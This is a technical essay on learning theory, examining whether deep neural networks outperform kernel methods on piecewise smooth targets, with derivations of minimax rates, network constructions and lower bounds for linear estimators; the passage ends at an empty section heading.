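# Do deep neural networks beat kernel methods because they learn non-smooth functions? The approximation-theory argument and its evidence

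## The claim and what is needed to judge it

Deep neural networks and kernel methods both learn from examples to predict an output from an input. A deep network passes the input through a stack of layers, each of which applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinear activation function. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers. A kernel method measures how similar a new input is to each training input and combines the training outputs according to those similarities. The theory of kernel methods is older and tidier, but deep networks have performed better on images and speech, and statisticians have tried to prove theorems that explain why.

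One proposed explanation for why deep networks outperform kernel methods comes from approximation theory, the study of how well functions of one type can approximate functions of another. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, argued that networks have the advantage when the function to be learned has jumps or kinks, and proved that their error on such functions shrinks faster than that of kernel methods. Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, extended the argument to other irregular functions.

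### The regression setting

The theorems concern regression. There are n training examples, and each output follows

Y = f\*(X) + noise.

The input X consists of D numbers between 0 and 1. The target function f\* is unknown. The noise is independent of the input and has mean zero and variance σ². A method takes the n examples and returns an estimate f̂. Its error is the squared gap between f̂(X) and f\*(X), averaged over new inputs and over random draws of the training data.

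This is the right quantity to compare, because the expected squared error in predicting a fresh noisy output equals this gap plus σ², and no method can reduce σ². Classification can be treated the same way if each class gets its own function and the label is the class whose function is largest.

### Kernel ridge regression and linear estimators

Kernel ridge regression is the standard kernel method. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that returns the similarity of two inputs, for instance exp(−|x − x′|²). Every kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm ‖f‖ that grows as f gets rougher. The method picks the function in that space that minimises

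(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the constant λ > 0 sets the price of roughness.

The space is usually infinite-dimensional, yet the minimiser has a closed formula, which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, derive in two steps. Any part of f that is orthogonal to the n functions k(·, xᵢ) changes nothing at the training inputs and only adds to the penalty, so the best f is a weighted sum of those n functions. Solving for the weights then gives

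f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the training outputs.

Everything to the left of y depends only on the inputs, the kernel and λ, so the prediction is a sum w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ whose weights don't depend on the outputs. For example, if two training inputs have similarity 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves, and nλ = 0.5, then at a new point with similarities 0.9 and 0.6 to them, the weights are 0.525 and 0.225, whatever the values of y₁ and y₂.

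Statisticians call any method of this form a linear estimator because its predictions are linear in the training outputs, even if the fitted curve is nonlinear in the input. The class includes smoothing splines, which are a special case of kernel ridge regression, and Gaussian process regression, whose mean prediction equals kernel ridge regression with λ = σ²/n. A trained network is not a linear estimator because the training outputs also affect the weights in its hidden layers, so the effect of y₁ on a prediction depends on all the other outputs.

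In practice people tune λ by cross-validation, which uses the outputs, so the tuned method is no longer strictly linear. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, reply that tuning from data cannot beat the ideal setting, and that the method with the ideal setting is usually linear. This argument is plausible for one or two tuning constants, but it is not quite a proof, because the ideal λ may differ from target to target, whereas the lower bounds for linear estimators apply to the worst-case error of a single fixed rule.

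### Smoothness and minimax rates

The theory measures smoothness by a number β, which need not be an integer. Let m be the largest integer strictly below β. A function has smoothness β, in the Hölder sense, if its partial derivatives up to order m exist and are bounded, and those of order m change by at most a constant times |x − x′|^(β − m) between any two points x and x′. For example, |x − 0.5|^1.5 has smoothness β = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because its first derivative grows like the square root of the distance from 0.5. Its second derivative is unbounded near 0.5, which rules out β = 2. A function with a jump does not have smoothness β for any β > 0.

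Methods can be compared over a fixed class of target functions, such as all functions with smoothness β and a common bound on their size. A method's worst-case error is its largest expected error on any target in the class. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast this risk shrinks as the sample size n grows. The linear minimax rate is defined the same way, but with only linear estimators allowed.

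A convergence rate leaves out constant factors, so a method with the better rate can still have the larger error at n = 500. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, suspects that in practice networks tend to outperform other methods only on large samples, which would fit a fast rate with a large constant.

### The tie on smooth functions

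For targets of smoothness β, the minimax rate is n^(−2β/(2β+D)), a result that goes back to a 1982 paper by Charles Stone. A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. We estimate f\* near a point by fitting a polynomial to the training examples inside a small cube of side h. The polynomial misses a β-smooth function by about h^β, which contributes about h^(2β) to the squared error. The cube holds about nh^D examples, so noise adds about 1/(nh^D). A smaller cube reduces the first term and increases the second. They balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+D)), where the total is about n^(−2β/(2β+D)).

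Kernel ridge regression reaches this rate. Kanagawa and colleagues give the conditions: the functions in the kernel's space must have some smoothness s greater than β, and λ must shrink like n^(−2s/(2β+D)). Gaussian process regression reaches it too when the smoothness of the assumed random functions matches β. (Some papers, such as *Convergence of Gaussian process regression* (2021), state the rate with half the exponent, because they do not square the error.)

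Neural networks can also reach the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is max(x, 0), and a network built from it computes a function made of linear pieces. Methods that use linear pieces normally stop benefiting from extra smoothness at β = 2. Schmidt-Hieber proved that depth removes this limit, so deep ReLU networks can come close to the minimax rate at any β.

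With β = 2 and D = 2, the error rate for both the kernel method and the network is n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so going from a thousand examples to a million removes 99% of the error. With D = 100, the rate for both is n^(−1/26), and the same increase in data removes only about 23%.

Networks and kernel methods therefore tie on β-smooth targets. Kernel methods already attain the minimax rate, which no method can beat, so no theorem about error rates on this class can favour networks. A theorem that favours networks needs a different class of targets. Imaizumi and Fukumizu chose piecewise smooth functions, which have smoothness β inside each of finitely many regions and may jump or kink on the boundaries. The boundaries have a separate smoothness, α.

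### Five conditions

A theorem about piecewise smooth functions does not by itself explain why networks do better in practice. The claim that networks beat kernel methods because their targets are non-smooth requires all of the following conditions, any of which could fail.

1. Networks attain a fast rate on non-smooth targets. Imaizumi and Fukumizu prove this for piecewise smooth functions and a network of suitable size. Up to logarithms, their rate is the slower of n^(−2β/(2β+D)), the cost of learning the smooth pieces, and n^(−α/(α+D−1)), the cost of locating the boundaries.

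2. Kernel methods cannot match it. A poor result for one kernel would prove little, since another kernel might do better, so the argument needs a lower bound for every linear estimator at once. The bound in the same paper, n^(−α/(2α+D−1)), leaves a gap for some combinations of α, β and D and none for others. It also says nothing about nonlinear rivals. The 2018 paper is explicit here: "we do not claim that every statistical method except DNNs misses the optimality". If some other nonlinear method did equally well, the comparison with kernels would survive, but the credit would no longer belong to networks in particular.

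3. Competing causes do not account for the gap. Hayakawa and Suzuki list three families of targets on which theory puts networks ahead of linear estimators. One of them consists of functions g(w·x) with g smooth, which have no jumps anywhere. What helps there is that the target depends on all D inputs through a single number. Schmidt-Hieber proves fast rates for a much wider range of such compositions, with an exponent that depends on how many variables each component function takes and not on D. A network's win on real data is compatible with either story.

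4. Training finds the good network. The theorems concern the empirical risk minimiser, the network with the lowest training error of all those in the class. Real training runs some form of gradient descent from a random start, and may end elsewhere. If it ends with a training error that exceeds the minimum by Δ, the error bound in Imaizumi and Fukumizu grows by Δ. This is more than slack in the proof: in Schmidt-Hieber's setting, once Δ is well above the theoretical rate, the true error is of the same order as Δ. At a million examples a rate of n^(−2/3) corresponds to an error of roughly 0.0001, and a shortfall of 0.01 would swamp it.

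5. Real targets are non-smooth. Imaizumi and Fukumizu motivate piecewise smooth functions by the edges in images. But an edge is a jump in brightness as a function of position within one picture, where D = 2. The target of an image classifier takes the whole picture as its input, and whether *that* function jumps is a different question.

Proofs can establish whether networks are fast and kernels slow on a given class of functions, but we need experiments and measurements to determine what training finds in practice and what real target functions look like.

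### Two misreadings

Kernel methods can learn functions with jumps, and the claim should not be taken to deny this. Many common kernels, including the Gaussian, are universal approximators, meaning that weighted sums of their similarity functions come arbitrarily close to any continuous function and, in mean squared distance, to a function with jumps. A function with jumps lies outside the kernel's own function space, but kernel methods can still learn it. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that kernel ridge regression attains the minimax rate even for targets rougher than anything in that space, provided λ shrinks quickly enough.

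A smooth method needs more data to fit a jump well. It blurs the jump over a strip of some width. Sharpening the fit narrows the strip but leaves fewer outputs to average at every point, so noise also grows far from the jump, where the blur did no harm. Imaizumi and Fukumizu describe the same trade-off in terms of parameters, saying that other methods need more of them to imitate a jump and that more parameters mean more variance.

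Kernel theory often measures smoothness in the Sobolev sense, which averages roughness over the domain instead of taking the worst point. By that measure, a step function with a single jump on an interval has smoothness just under 1/2. Setting β = 1/2 and D = 1 in the usual rate gives n^(−1/2), so kernel ridge regression does learn the step, at very nearly that rate. Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that no linear estimator can do better over piecewise constant functions, while networks reach n^(−1) up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as much data with the kernel method and about ten times as much with the network.

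Smooth networks can also fit targets with corners and jumps, so it is also a misreading to credit the result to ReLU's corner at zero. Imaizumi and Fukumizu prove the same rate for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which make the fitted function smooth too. The fitted function only has to be steep. For example, 1/(1 + exp(−1000x)) climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 over an interval less than 0.01 wide, and its mean squared distance from a true step is tiny. A closer approximation needs larger weights but not more of them, since six non-zero weights are enough at any accuracy. The need for large weights may be a weak point, because Schmidt-Hieber observes that trained networks usually have small weights, and he caps the weights at 1 in his own theory for that reason.

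Using a kernel with a kink does not help a kernel method in these theorems. The lower bound covers all linear estimators, whose weights wᵢ(x) can be almost any functions of the inputs, including functions with jumps. A linear estimator's prediction can therefore jump, but the inputs alone determine where its weights jump, and only the outputs carry information about where f\* jumps.

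## Calculating a deep network's error rate on a piecewise smooth target

To prove the fast rate for deep networks, Imaizumi and Fukumizu construct, for any piecewise smooth target, a network that approximates it with few weights. They then show that the network with the lowest training error among all those of the same size does nearly as well. The full proofs are long, but the exponents can be derived with a few lines of arithmetic.

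### The piecewise smooth class

Imagine a photograph of a hill against the sky. The input is a position in the picture, so D = 2, and the output is the brightness at that position. Brightness changes gradually across the hillside and gradually across the sky, and it jumps at the skyline. If the skyline stands at height h(x₁) above the point x₁ on the bottom edge, the target is

f\*(x₁, x₂) = ground(x₁, x₂) where x₂ < h(x₁), and sky(x₁, x₂) where x₂ ≥ h(x₁).

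Here β is the smoothness of the two brightness functions, ground and sky, and α is the smoothness of the skyline h. A rolling hill has a large α, while a jagged ridge has an α near 1. They are independent, so a plain grey mountain under a plain white sky can have a very large β and a small α.

The general definition works the same way in D dimensions. It uses J surfaces, each of which gives one coordinate as an α-smooth function of the other D − 1. Each surface splits the input cube in two, so together they cut it into cells. The definition groups these cells into M pieces and assigns a β-smooth function to each. M and J stay fixed as n grows.

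Pieces can have corners where surfaces cross, so α need not drop to 1 for a roof with one sharp ridge. A disc also qualifies, as the region enclosed by four curves, two giving x₂ as a function of x₁ and two giving x₁ as a function of x₂. The class also includes every function that is β-smooth on the whole cube, because neighbouring pieces may have the same function.

The definition changed slightly between the two papers. In the 2018 version, Imaizumi and Fukumizu let pieces overlap, and their error bound grows like M²J². In the later version, pieces can't overlap, and the bound grows in proportion to M.

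### Approximating the smooth pieces

The method for the smooth parts comes from Dmitry Yarotsky's 2017 paper *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. It divides the input cube into small cubes of side 1/ℓ and replaces the function in each one with its Taylor polynomial around the centre. For a β-smooth function, the error is about ℓ^(−β). There are ℓ^D small cubes, each with a few coefficients of its own, so a network with S non-zero weights can represent about S cubes. So ℓ is about S^(1/D), and the squared error is about S^(−2β/D).

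Polynomials need multiplication, and a ReLU network computes only linear pieces. Yarotsky's solution starts from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, which reduces multiplication to squaring. To square a number between 0 and 1, take the tent function, which rises as 2x up to x = 1/2 and falls as 2 − 2x after that. Two ReLU units can compute it. Applying the tent t times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2^(t−1) teeth, which we can call T_t, and

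x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − T_m(x)/4^m.

With m sawteeth, the error is at most 4^(−m−1), so each extra layer cuts it by a factor of four. Five sawteeth bring it below 0.00025. Accurate multiplication therefore adds only logarithmic factors to the size of the network, and the number of weights, S, depends mostly on the number of small cubes.

### Making a step

A ReLU network cannot output a true jump, but two units can imitate one. The function

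(ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − ε))/ε

is 0 for t below 0, climbs in a straight line to 1 at t = ε, and stays at 1 from there on. It differs from a true step only on the ramp, where the squared error adds up to ε/3. It has five non-zero weights: two that bring t in, one offset, and two that carry the results out. A ramp ten times narrower has a tenth of the squared error and still has five weights.

What grows is the size of the outgoing weights, which are 1/ε and −1/ε. For a squared error of 0.0001, ε has to be 0.0003 and the weights are about 3,300. (The ReLU case of the lemma in Imaizumi and Fukumizu contains a slip that understates this growth, but their general limit on weight size is loose enough to absorb it.)

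Extra layers can replace these large weights. Suppose two units in one layer both hold the value a, and both pass it with weight 1 to each of two units in the next layer. Those units then hold 2a. Twelve such layers multiply a value by 4,096 without any weight above 1, using four weights per layer. Imaizumi and Fukumizu also point out more generally that adding layers reduces how large the construction's weights need to be.

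*Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (Davis, Motamed and Runborg, 2026) approximates a jump with a network built from sine waves. The first layer computes sin(πx/2), and each later layer replaces the current value y with y + sin(πy)/π. This roughly doubles y near zero and leaves 1 and −1 unchanged. At x = 0.01 the output is 0.016 after one layer and 0.98 after eight. The mean squared error against a true jump from −1 to 1 roughly halves with each layer, and no weight exceeds π. The theorems show only that good weights exist for functions of one variable, so they give no error rate for learning from noisy data. They do suggest that steep weights are a feature of one construction and that networks can represent jumps without them.

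One could also use units that output a true step. A network made only of these units computes piecewise constant functions, but *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) proves that adding some linear units or connections that skip layers lets it reach the minimax rate on β-smooth targets, up to logarithmic factors. In practice, such networks are hard to train by gradient descent because a step has zero slope almost everywhere.

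### Placing the step along an edge

A boundary in D dimensions is a step applied to a smooth function. Write x′ for the first D − 1 coordinates. The function that is 1 above the surface x_D = h(x′) and 0 below it equals

step(x_D − h(x′)).

*Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2017) calls this a horizon function and approximates it in this form. One part of the network approximates h by ĥ, using the method for smooth functions. The next part subtracts ĥ(x′) from x_D and feeds the result to the step.

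Because the network can compose functions, it only has to approximate h, which is smooth and has one input fewer than the target. Five more weights then produce the jump at every point of the curved surface.

Covering the skyline in small tiles of uniform brightness takes many more pieces than fitting it with polynomials. With α = 2, ten short polynomials, each covering a stretch of width 0.1, locate the skyline to within about 0.1² = 0.01. Tiles need sides of about 0.01 for the same accuracy, so it takes about a hundred of them to line the skyline. An accuracy of 0.0001 takes a hundred polynomials or ten thousand tiles.

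With S weights for h, a function of D − 1 variables, the network approximates the edge surface to within about δ = S^(−α/(D−1)). The true and approximate surfaces are separated by a thin strip of volume about δ, and throughout that strip the output is wrong by the full height of the jump. The squared error from the edge is therefore about δ, whereas an error of δ in a smooth piece adds only δ². Imaizumi and Fukumizu's formal lemma has the right exponent, but their informal explanation says the total error is at most the error of the step plus the error of the smooth function. Taken literally, this would give δ², which is too optimistic because a step turns a tiny error in its input into a full-sized error in its output.

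Petersen and Voigtlaender obtain the same number of weights with a depth that grows with α but not as the accuracy improves. For D = 2 and α = 2, their explicit upper bound comes to 40 layers, which is probably far more than the task needs.

### Assembling the parts

For the photograph, the network computes

ground + step(x₂ − h(x₁)) × (sky − ground),

which takes one multiplication. In general, multiplying the steps of several surfaces picks out a cell, adding cells gives a piece, and the network multiplies each piece by its smooth function and adds up the results.

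The errors come from inaccurate smooth functions inside the pieces, from misplaced boundaries, and from inexact multiplication. More layers make the multiplication error negligible, so for a network with S non-zero weights

squared approximation error ≈ S^(−2β/D) + S^(−α/(D−1)).

### Adding the noise

A good network exists, but the method has to pick one using n noisy examples. Let g be the good approximating network and f̂ the network with the lowest training error. The training error of f̂ is no higher than that of g, and expanding the squares turns this into

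average of (f̂ − f\*)² ≤ average of (g − f\*)² + (2/n) Σ ξᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)),

where the averages run over the training inputs and ξᵢ is the noise in the i-th output. The last sum is large only when f̂ follows the noise. For a network chosen in advance it would average out to zero. But the method chooses f̂ after seeing the outputs, and a richer class contains more networks that happen to match the noise.

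To measure how rich the class is, replace it with a finite list of N networks, such that every network in the class lies within about 1/n of one on the list. If the network has L layers and no weight above B, then

log N ≤ S · log(2n L B^L (S + 1)^L).

The largest of N chance correlations grows only like the square root of log N. After some algebra, this implies that noise adds about (log N)/n to the squared error, which is S/n up to logarithms. The weight limit B appears only inside the logarithm, so the large weights needed for steep steps also add little to this error. Raising B from n to n³ only multiplies the logarithm by about three.

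The total squared error is therefore about

S^(−2β/D) + S^(−α/(D−1)) + S/n.

A larger network approximates better and follows more noise. Setting S^(−2β/D) equal to S/n gives S = n^(D/(2β+D)) and an error of n^(−2β/(2β+D)). Setting S^(−α/(D−1)) equal to S/n gives S = n^((D−1)/(α+D−1)) and an error of n^(−α/(α+D−1)). A network with enough weights for both jobs has an error of

max{n^(−2β/(2β+D)), n^(−α/(α+D−1))}, up to logarithms.

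The second term, the error from locating the boundaries, is larger when α < 2β(D−1)/D. This condition is α < β in two dimensions and roughly α < 2β in high dimensions, where the boundaries therefore determine the error rate unless they are about twice as smooth as the pieces.

### Two dimensions, with numbers

Let D = 2 and α = β = 2, which is exactly the tie between the two costs. Both calculations give S = n^(1/3) and an error of n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms:

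| | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights S | 10 | 100 |
| Error from smooth pieces, S^(−2) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Error from the edge, S^(−2) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Error from noise, S/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With a million examples, the network places the skyline to within about 0.0001 of the picture's side, which is finer than the spacing of about 0.001 between neighbouring examples. It can do this because the edge is smooth, so it can pool examples along the edge's length. The network represents the skyline as about a hundred stretches, each 0.01 wide, and a strip 0.01 wide and 0.0001 high contains one example on average. A much thinner strip would probably contain no examples, so there would be no data to determine whether the edge runs above or below it.

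The table is a guide to scaling, not a network design. Ten weights would be too few, since the step alone takes five. The proved bound also has a factor of (log n)², which is about 48 at a thousand examples and 191 at a million. With that factor, the bound at n = 1,000 is 0.48, which is worse than predicting a constant for a target that stays between 0 and 1. A thousand times more data then reduces the bound 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

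The rate is still slow in absolute terms when D is large, because composition handles the jump but does not remove the rate's dependence on the number of input variables. With D = 100 and α = β = 2, the boundary term is n^(−2/101), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces the error by about 13%.

### Why no method can do better

To show that the rate is optimal, Imaizumi and Fukumizu count how many clearly different functions the class contains. This count, called the packing number, is the largest number of functions that can be chosen from the class so that every two are at least ε apart, here in root mean squared distance.

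For smooth functions, we can divide the cube into cells of side ε^(1/β) and, in each cell, either add a bump of height about ε or leave it out. The choice is independent in each of the ε^(−D/β) cells, so the logarithm of the packing number is about ε^(−D/β).

For boundaries, we divide the base of the surface into cells of width w, and in each cell we either raise the surface by w^α or leave it unchanged. Two surfaces that differ in a sizable fraction of the cells enclose a volume of about w^α between them, which is also their squared distance. Setting this equal to ε² gives w = ε^(2/α), so there are about ε^(−2(D−1)/α) free choices, one per cell.

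Now suppose a method could always estimate the target to within less than ε/2. It could then identify which function in the packing had produced the data. But the outputs are noisy, and n of them carry only about nε² units of information for telling apart functions at distance ε. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the method will often pick the wrong function unless this information is comparable to the logarithm of the packing number. The smallest achievable ε therefore satisfies

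nε² ≈ ε^(−D/β) + ε^(−2(D−1)/α),

and solving for ε² gives the same two exponents as the network's error. The networks are optimal over this class up to logarithms, at least for α and β of 1 or more, which the theorem requires.

The boundary rate is much older than the theorem about networks. Mammen and Tsybakov derived it in 1995 for estimating sets with smooth boundaries.

### What the proof assumes

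The network in the theory is sparse, with at most S non-zero weights. The estimator minimises training error over all such networks, wherever the non-zero weights are placed. Ordinary training adjusts every weight of a fixed architecture, such as a fully connected network, and does not search over these placements.

The best network size depends on α and β, which nobody knows in advance. With D = 2, β = 2, a million examples and a true α of 1, the best size is about 1,000 weights and the error is about 0.001. Someone who assumed α = 2 would use 100 weights and get an edge error of 0.01, ten times larger. Assuming that α and β are known is the least worrying of the assumptions, because people routinely try several network sizes and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data.

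The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimiser. In their 2018 paper, Imaizumi and Fukumizu propose a Bayesian estimator that does not need this assumption. It averages over all settings of the weights in a fixed sparse architecture, giving more influence to those that fit the data well, and reaches the same rate. Computing this average is also hard, though, so the estimator largely replaces one computational problem with another.

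Finally, the density of the inputs must stay between two positive constants everywhere in the cube. This is reasonable when the inputs are positions in a picture, but much less so when each input is a whole picture, because photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

### Networks without sparsity or growing depth

Recent papers have mostly tried to remove the assumption that the network is sparse. *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) objects that the locations of the non-zero weights are unknown, so the theoretical method would have to search over architectures. It credits Kohler and Langer (2021) and Yang (2025) with showing that fully connected networks also reach the minimax rate on smooth targets, and extends this result to targets that are smoother in some directions than in others.

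Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, adapts Yarotsky's construction to fully connected networks. Yarotsky's network places about S small subnetworks side by side, so it is about S units wide and lacks most of its possible connections. A fully connected network of that width has about S² weights per layer, which raises the noise term. With D = 2, β = 2 and a million examples, that means 10,000 weights per layer when 100 would be enough. Tang rearranges the computation into a network only about √S wide, or 10 units in this example, so it has about 100 weights per layer even when fully connected. Its depth grows like log n. The resulting error rate is n^(−2β/(2β+D)) up to logarithms. An earlier theorem by Farrell and colleagues gave a rate of n^(−β/(β+D)), which in this example is an error of 0.001 instead of 0.0001.

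Tang proves this only for smooth targets, but extending it to piecewise smooth targets looks routine. The construction needs networks for the pieces and for the surfaces h, which are all smooth functions. Placing k fully connected networks inside a single larger one multiplies the number of weights by about k², which is a constant when the number of pieces and surfaces is fixed. However, Imaizumi and Fukumizu's theorem assumes sparsity, so the fully connected version for targets with jumps is a plausible extrapolation that these papers don't establish.

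Depth need not grow either, if the activation function is smooth. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, prove that fully connected networks of depth six or seven reach the minimax rate for every β, with activations such as the sigmoid or GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. They also prove that ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot approximate at the optimal rate for every β. But the weights in their construction may be enormous. For D = 2 and β = 2, their limit on weight size is ε^(−6.5) for a root mean squared error of ε, or 10^13 when ε = 0.01. The statistical theory still holds because it depends only on the logarithm of the weight size, but training produces nothing close to such a network. These results are also for smooth targets.

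The closest recent result on boundaries is *Rate-optimal neural boundary detection from unlabeled noisy images* (2026), which studies how to outline an object in a noisy picture when nobody has marked which pixels belong to it. A network of fixed depth and growing width locates the outline at the two-dimensional minimax rate, up to a logarithmic factor, even with several objects in the picture. The right width depends on the unknown smoothness of the outline, but according to the paper, existing adaptive methods could probably remove this dependence without much difficulty.

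## Calculating the best error rate a kernel method can reach

The network's rate on piecewise smooth targets is an advantage only if no kernel method can match it. The simplest test case is a target with a single jump.

### One jump on a line

Suppose the target is 0 to the left of an unknown point t and 1 to the right of it. The training inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, as large as the jump. The simplest linear estimator is a moving average, which predicts the value at x by averaging the outputs of all training inputs within b/2 of x.

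Without noise, the moving average turns the jump into a ramp of width b. Its error is 1/2 at the jump and falls to zero at a distance of b/2, so the squared error adds up to b/12. Each window holds about nb examples, so noise adds σ²/(nb). The total is

b/12 + σ²/(nb).

The two terms balance at b = σ√(12/n), where the total is σ/√(3n), so the error falls as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples and σ = 1, the best window is about 0.035 wide and the error is about 0.0058.

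We can instead fit a single step by least squares, trying every location and keeping the one with the lowest training error. A step misplaced by a distance δ has squared error δ. Noise typically shifts the fitted step past only a few examples, and the average error is about 3σ²/n by a rough random-walk calculation, or 0.0003 at n = 10,000. This method is nonlinear because changing one output can move the whole step.

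A cleverer set of weights might still beat the moving average. Ruling that out takes a theorem about all linear estimators.

### The convex-hull theorem

Hayakawa and Suzuki prove such a theorem by looking at averages of targets. The convex hull of a class of functions is the set of all weighted averages of its members, and the closed convex hull also includes the limits of such averages. According to the theorem, the best worst-case error on a class is the same as on its closed convex hull, as long as the method is affine, meaning that it has the form

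f̂(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)Y₁ + … + wₙ(x)Yₙ,

where all the w's depend only on the inputs. Linear estimators are the case w₀ = 0. Gaussian process regression with a non-zero prior mean is affine but not linear.

To prove it, fix an affine estimator, take two targets f and g from the class, and let h = tf + (1−t)g for some t between 0 and 1. Imagine three training sets with the same inputs and the same noise, one for each target. Every output in the third set is then a weighted average of the matching outputs in the other two:

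h(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ = t(f(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ) + (1−t)(g(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ).

The inputs are the same, so the w's are the same in all three cases, and the predictions average in the same way as the outputs. The prediction errors therefore do too:

e_h(x) = t·e_f(x) + (1−t)·e_g(x).

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Taking expectations over new inputs and training data gives

R(h) ≤ t·R(f) + (1−t)·R(g),

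where R is the expected squared error. So R(h) is at most the larger of R(f) and R(g). Averages of more functions follow by adding one function at a time.

The remaining case is a function h that the averages h₁, h₂, … approach in mean squared distance. Some subsequence converges to h at almost every point, so with probability one it converges at all n training inputs, and the estimator's predictions converge too. Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of non-negative quantities, then implies that R(h) is no larger than the largest possible error on the averages.

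The estimator's worst-case error on the closed hull is therefore no larger than on the original class. It is also no smaller, because the hull contains the class, so the two errors are equal. This holds for every affine estimator, so the lowest worst-case error an affine estimator can reach is the same on both sets, which completes the proof.

The proof fails for nonlinear methods because averaging two target functions need not average the method's predictions. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.3 and g does so at 0.7. Their equal average is a staircase with height 1/2 between the jumps. Fitting a single step from 0 to 1 works well on f and on g, but on the staircase it is wrong by 1/2 over a stretch of length 0.4, which gives a squared error of 0.1 however many examples there are. This failure doesn't matter if the target is never a staircase. A linear estimator must do at least as well on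 the staircase as on the worse of the two steps, and its error from noise is larger as a result, even when the target is always a single step.

### Functions of bounded variation

If a step's jump location is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average step is the straight line f(x) = x rather than a staircase. Similarly, any increasing function is a limit of averages of steps. Hayakawa and Suzuki show that k steps are enough to approximate an increasing function from 0 to 1 with mean squared error at most 1/k.

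A function has bounded variation if its rises and falls add up to a finite total, and every such function is the difference of two increasing functions. The closed hull of the functions with one jump of size at most C contains every function whose total variation and starting value are both at most C in size. Three numbers describe a function with one jump: its starting level and the jump's location and size. A linear estimator must learn both kinds of function equally well, even though no finite list of numbers can describe a general function of bounded variation.

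*Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (Sadhanala, Wang and Tibshirani, 2016) reviews the known error rates for estimating one-dimensional functions of bounded variation, which go back to a 1998 paper by Donoho and Johnstone. The best method of any kind has an error rate of n^(−2/3), and the best linear method has a rate of n^(−1/2). By the convex-hull theorem, n^(−1/2) is also the best rate linear estimators can reach on functions with a single jump, where networks reach about 1/n.

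Hayakawa and Suzuki present non-convexity as a unified explanation of the gap between networks and linear methods, but it explains only part of the gap here. The functions of bounded variation already form a convex class, so the theorem doesn't explain why linear estimators still fall short on them. Having to learn the whole convex hull explains why the rate worsens from 1/n to n^(−2/3), and something else must explain the rest of the gap. Hayakawa and Suzuki mention in a remark that, in related settings, earlier authors replaced the convex hull with a larger set called the quadratic hull.

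Sadhanala and colleagues explain this more intuitively. A linear smoother can produce estimates that are smooth everywhere or wiggly everywhere, but not smooth in some places and wiggly in others. To reach a squared error of ε on this class, a linear smoother needs about ε^(−1/2) times as many examples as the best method, which is a hundred times as many when ε = 0.0001.

### A direct calculation for one jump

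We can also derive this limit directly, which gives the constant. We choose the jump location t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The prediction error of an affine estimator is linear in the target and the noise, so its average square depends on the random target only through the target's mean and covariance. The random step has mean x at the point x, and the covariance between its values at x and y is x(1 − y) for x ≤ y.

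This is exactly the covariance of a Brownian bridge, a random path that is jagged everywhere and starts and ends at zero. So an affine estimator, averaged over jump locations, does no better on a single clean step than on a straight line plus a Brownian bridge. The two curves look clearly different, but means and covariances don't capture the difference.

For a Gaussian path with a known covariance, the best estimator is Gaussian process regression, and its error is easy to bound. The Brownian bridge is a sum of independent sine waves, of which the j-th has variance λⱼ = 1/(π²j²). If the data measured each wave separately, with noise variance σ²/n, the best linear estimate of the j-th wave would have an error of

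1/(1/λⱼ + n/σ²).

This is at most the smaller of λⱼ and σ²/n, and at least half of it. Random inputs make the waves interfere, but by a convexity argument this can only raise the average error. Summing over all waves gives about σ/(2√n). The worst-case error is at least as large as the average, so no affine estimator can have a worst-case error below this.

For a jump from 0 to 1, σ = 1 and n = 10,000:

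| | Formula | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for every affine estimator | σ/(2√n) | 0.0050 |
| Best moving average | σ/√(3n) | 0.0058 |
| Least-squares fit of one step | about 3σ²/n | 0.0003 |
| Proved network bound, with its constant set to 1 | (log n)³/n | 0.078 |

The error of the plain moving average is only about 15% above the limit, so better kernels have little to offer on this problem.

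The last row is less favorable to networks. Hayakawa and Suzuki's bound has three logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. Even with the constant set to 1, it drops below n^(−1/2) only at about 24 million examples. That large number is probably due mostly to a loose proof. The theorem lets the depth and the number of weights grow with log n, but four ReLU units are enough to approximate a step, and for a network of fixed size the same argument gives only one logarithmic factor. Still, the theorem does not guarantee that the network beats kernel methods at n = 10,000.

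### Total variation in two dimensions

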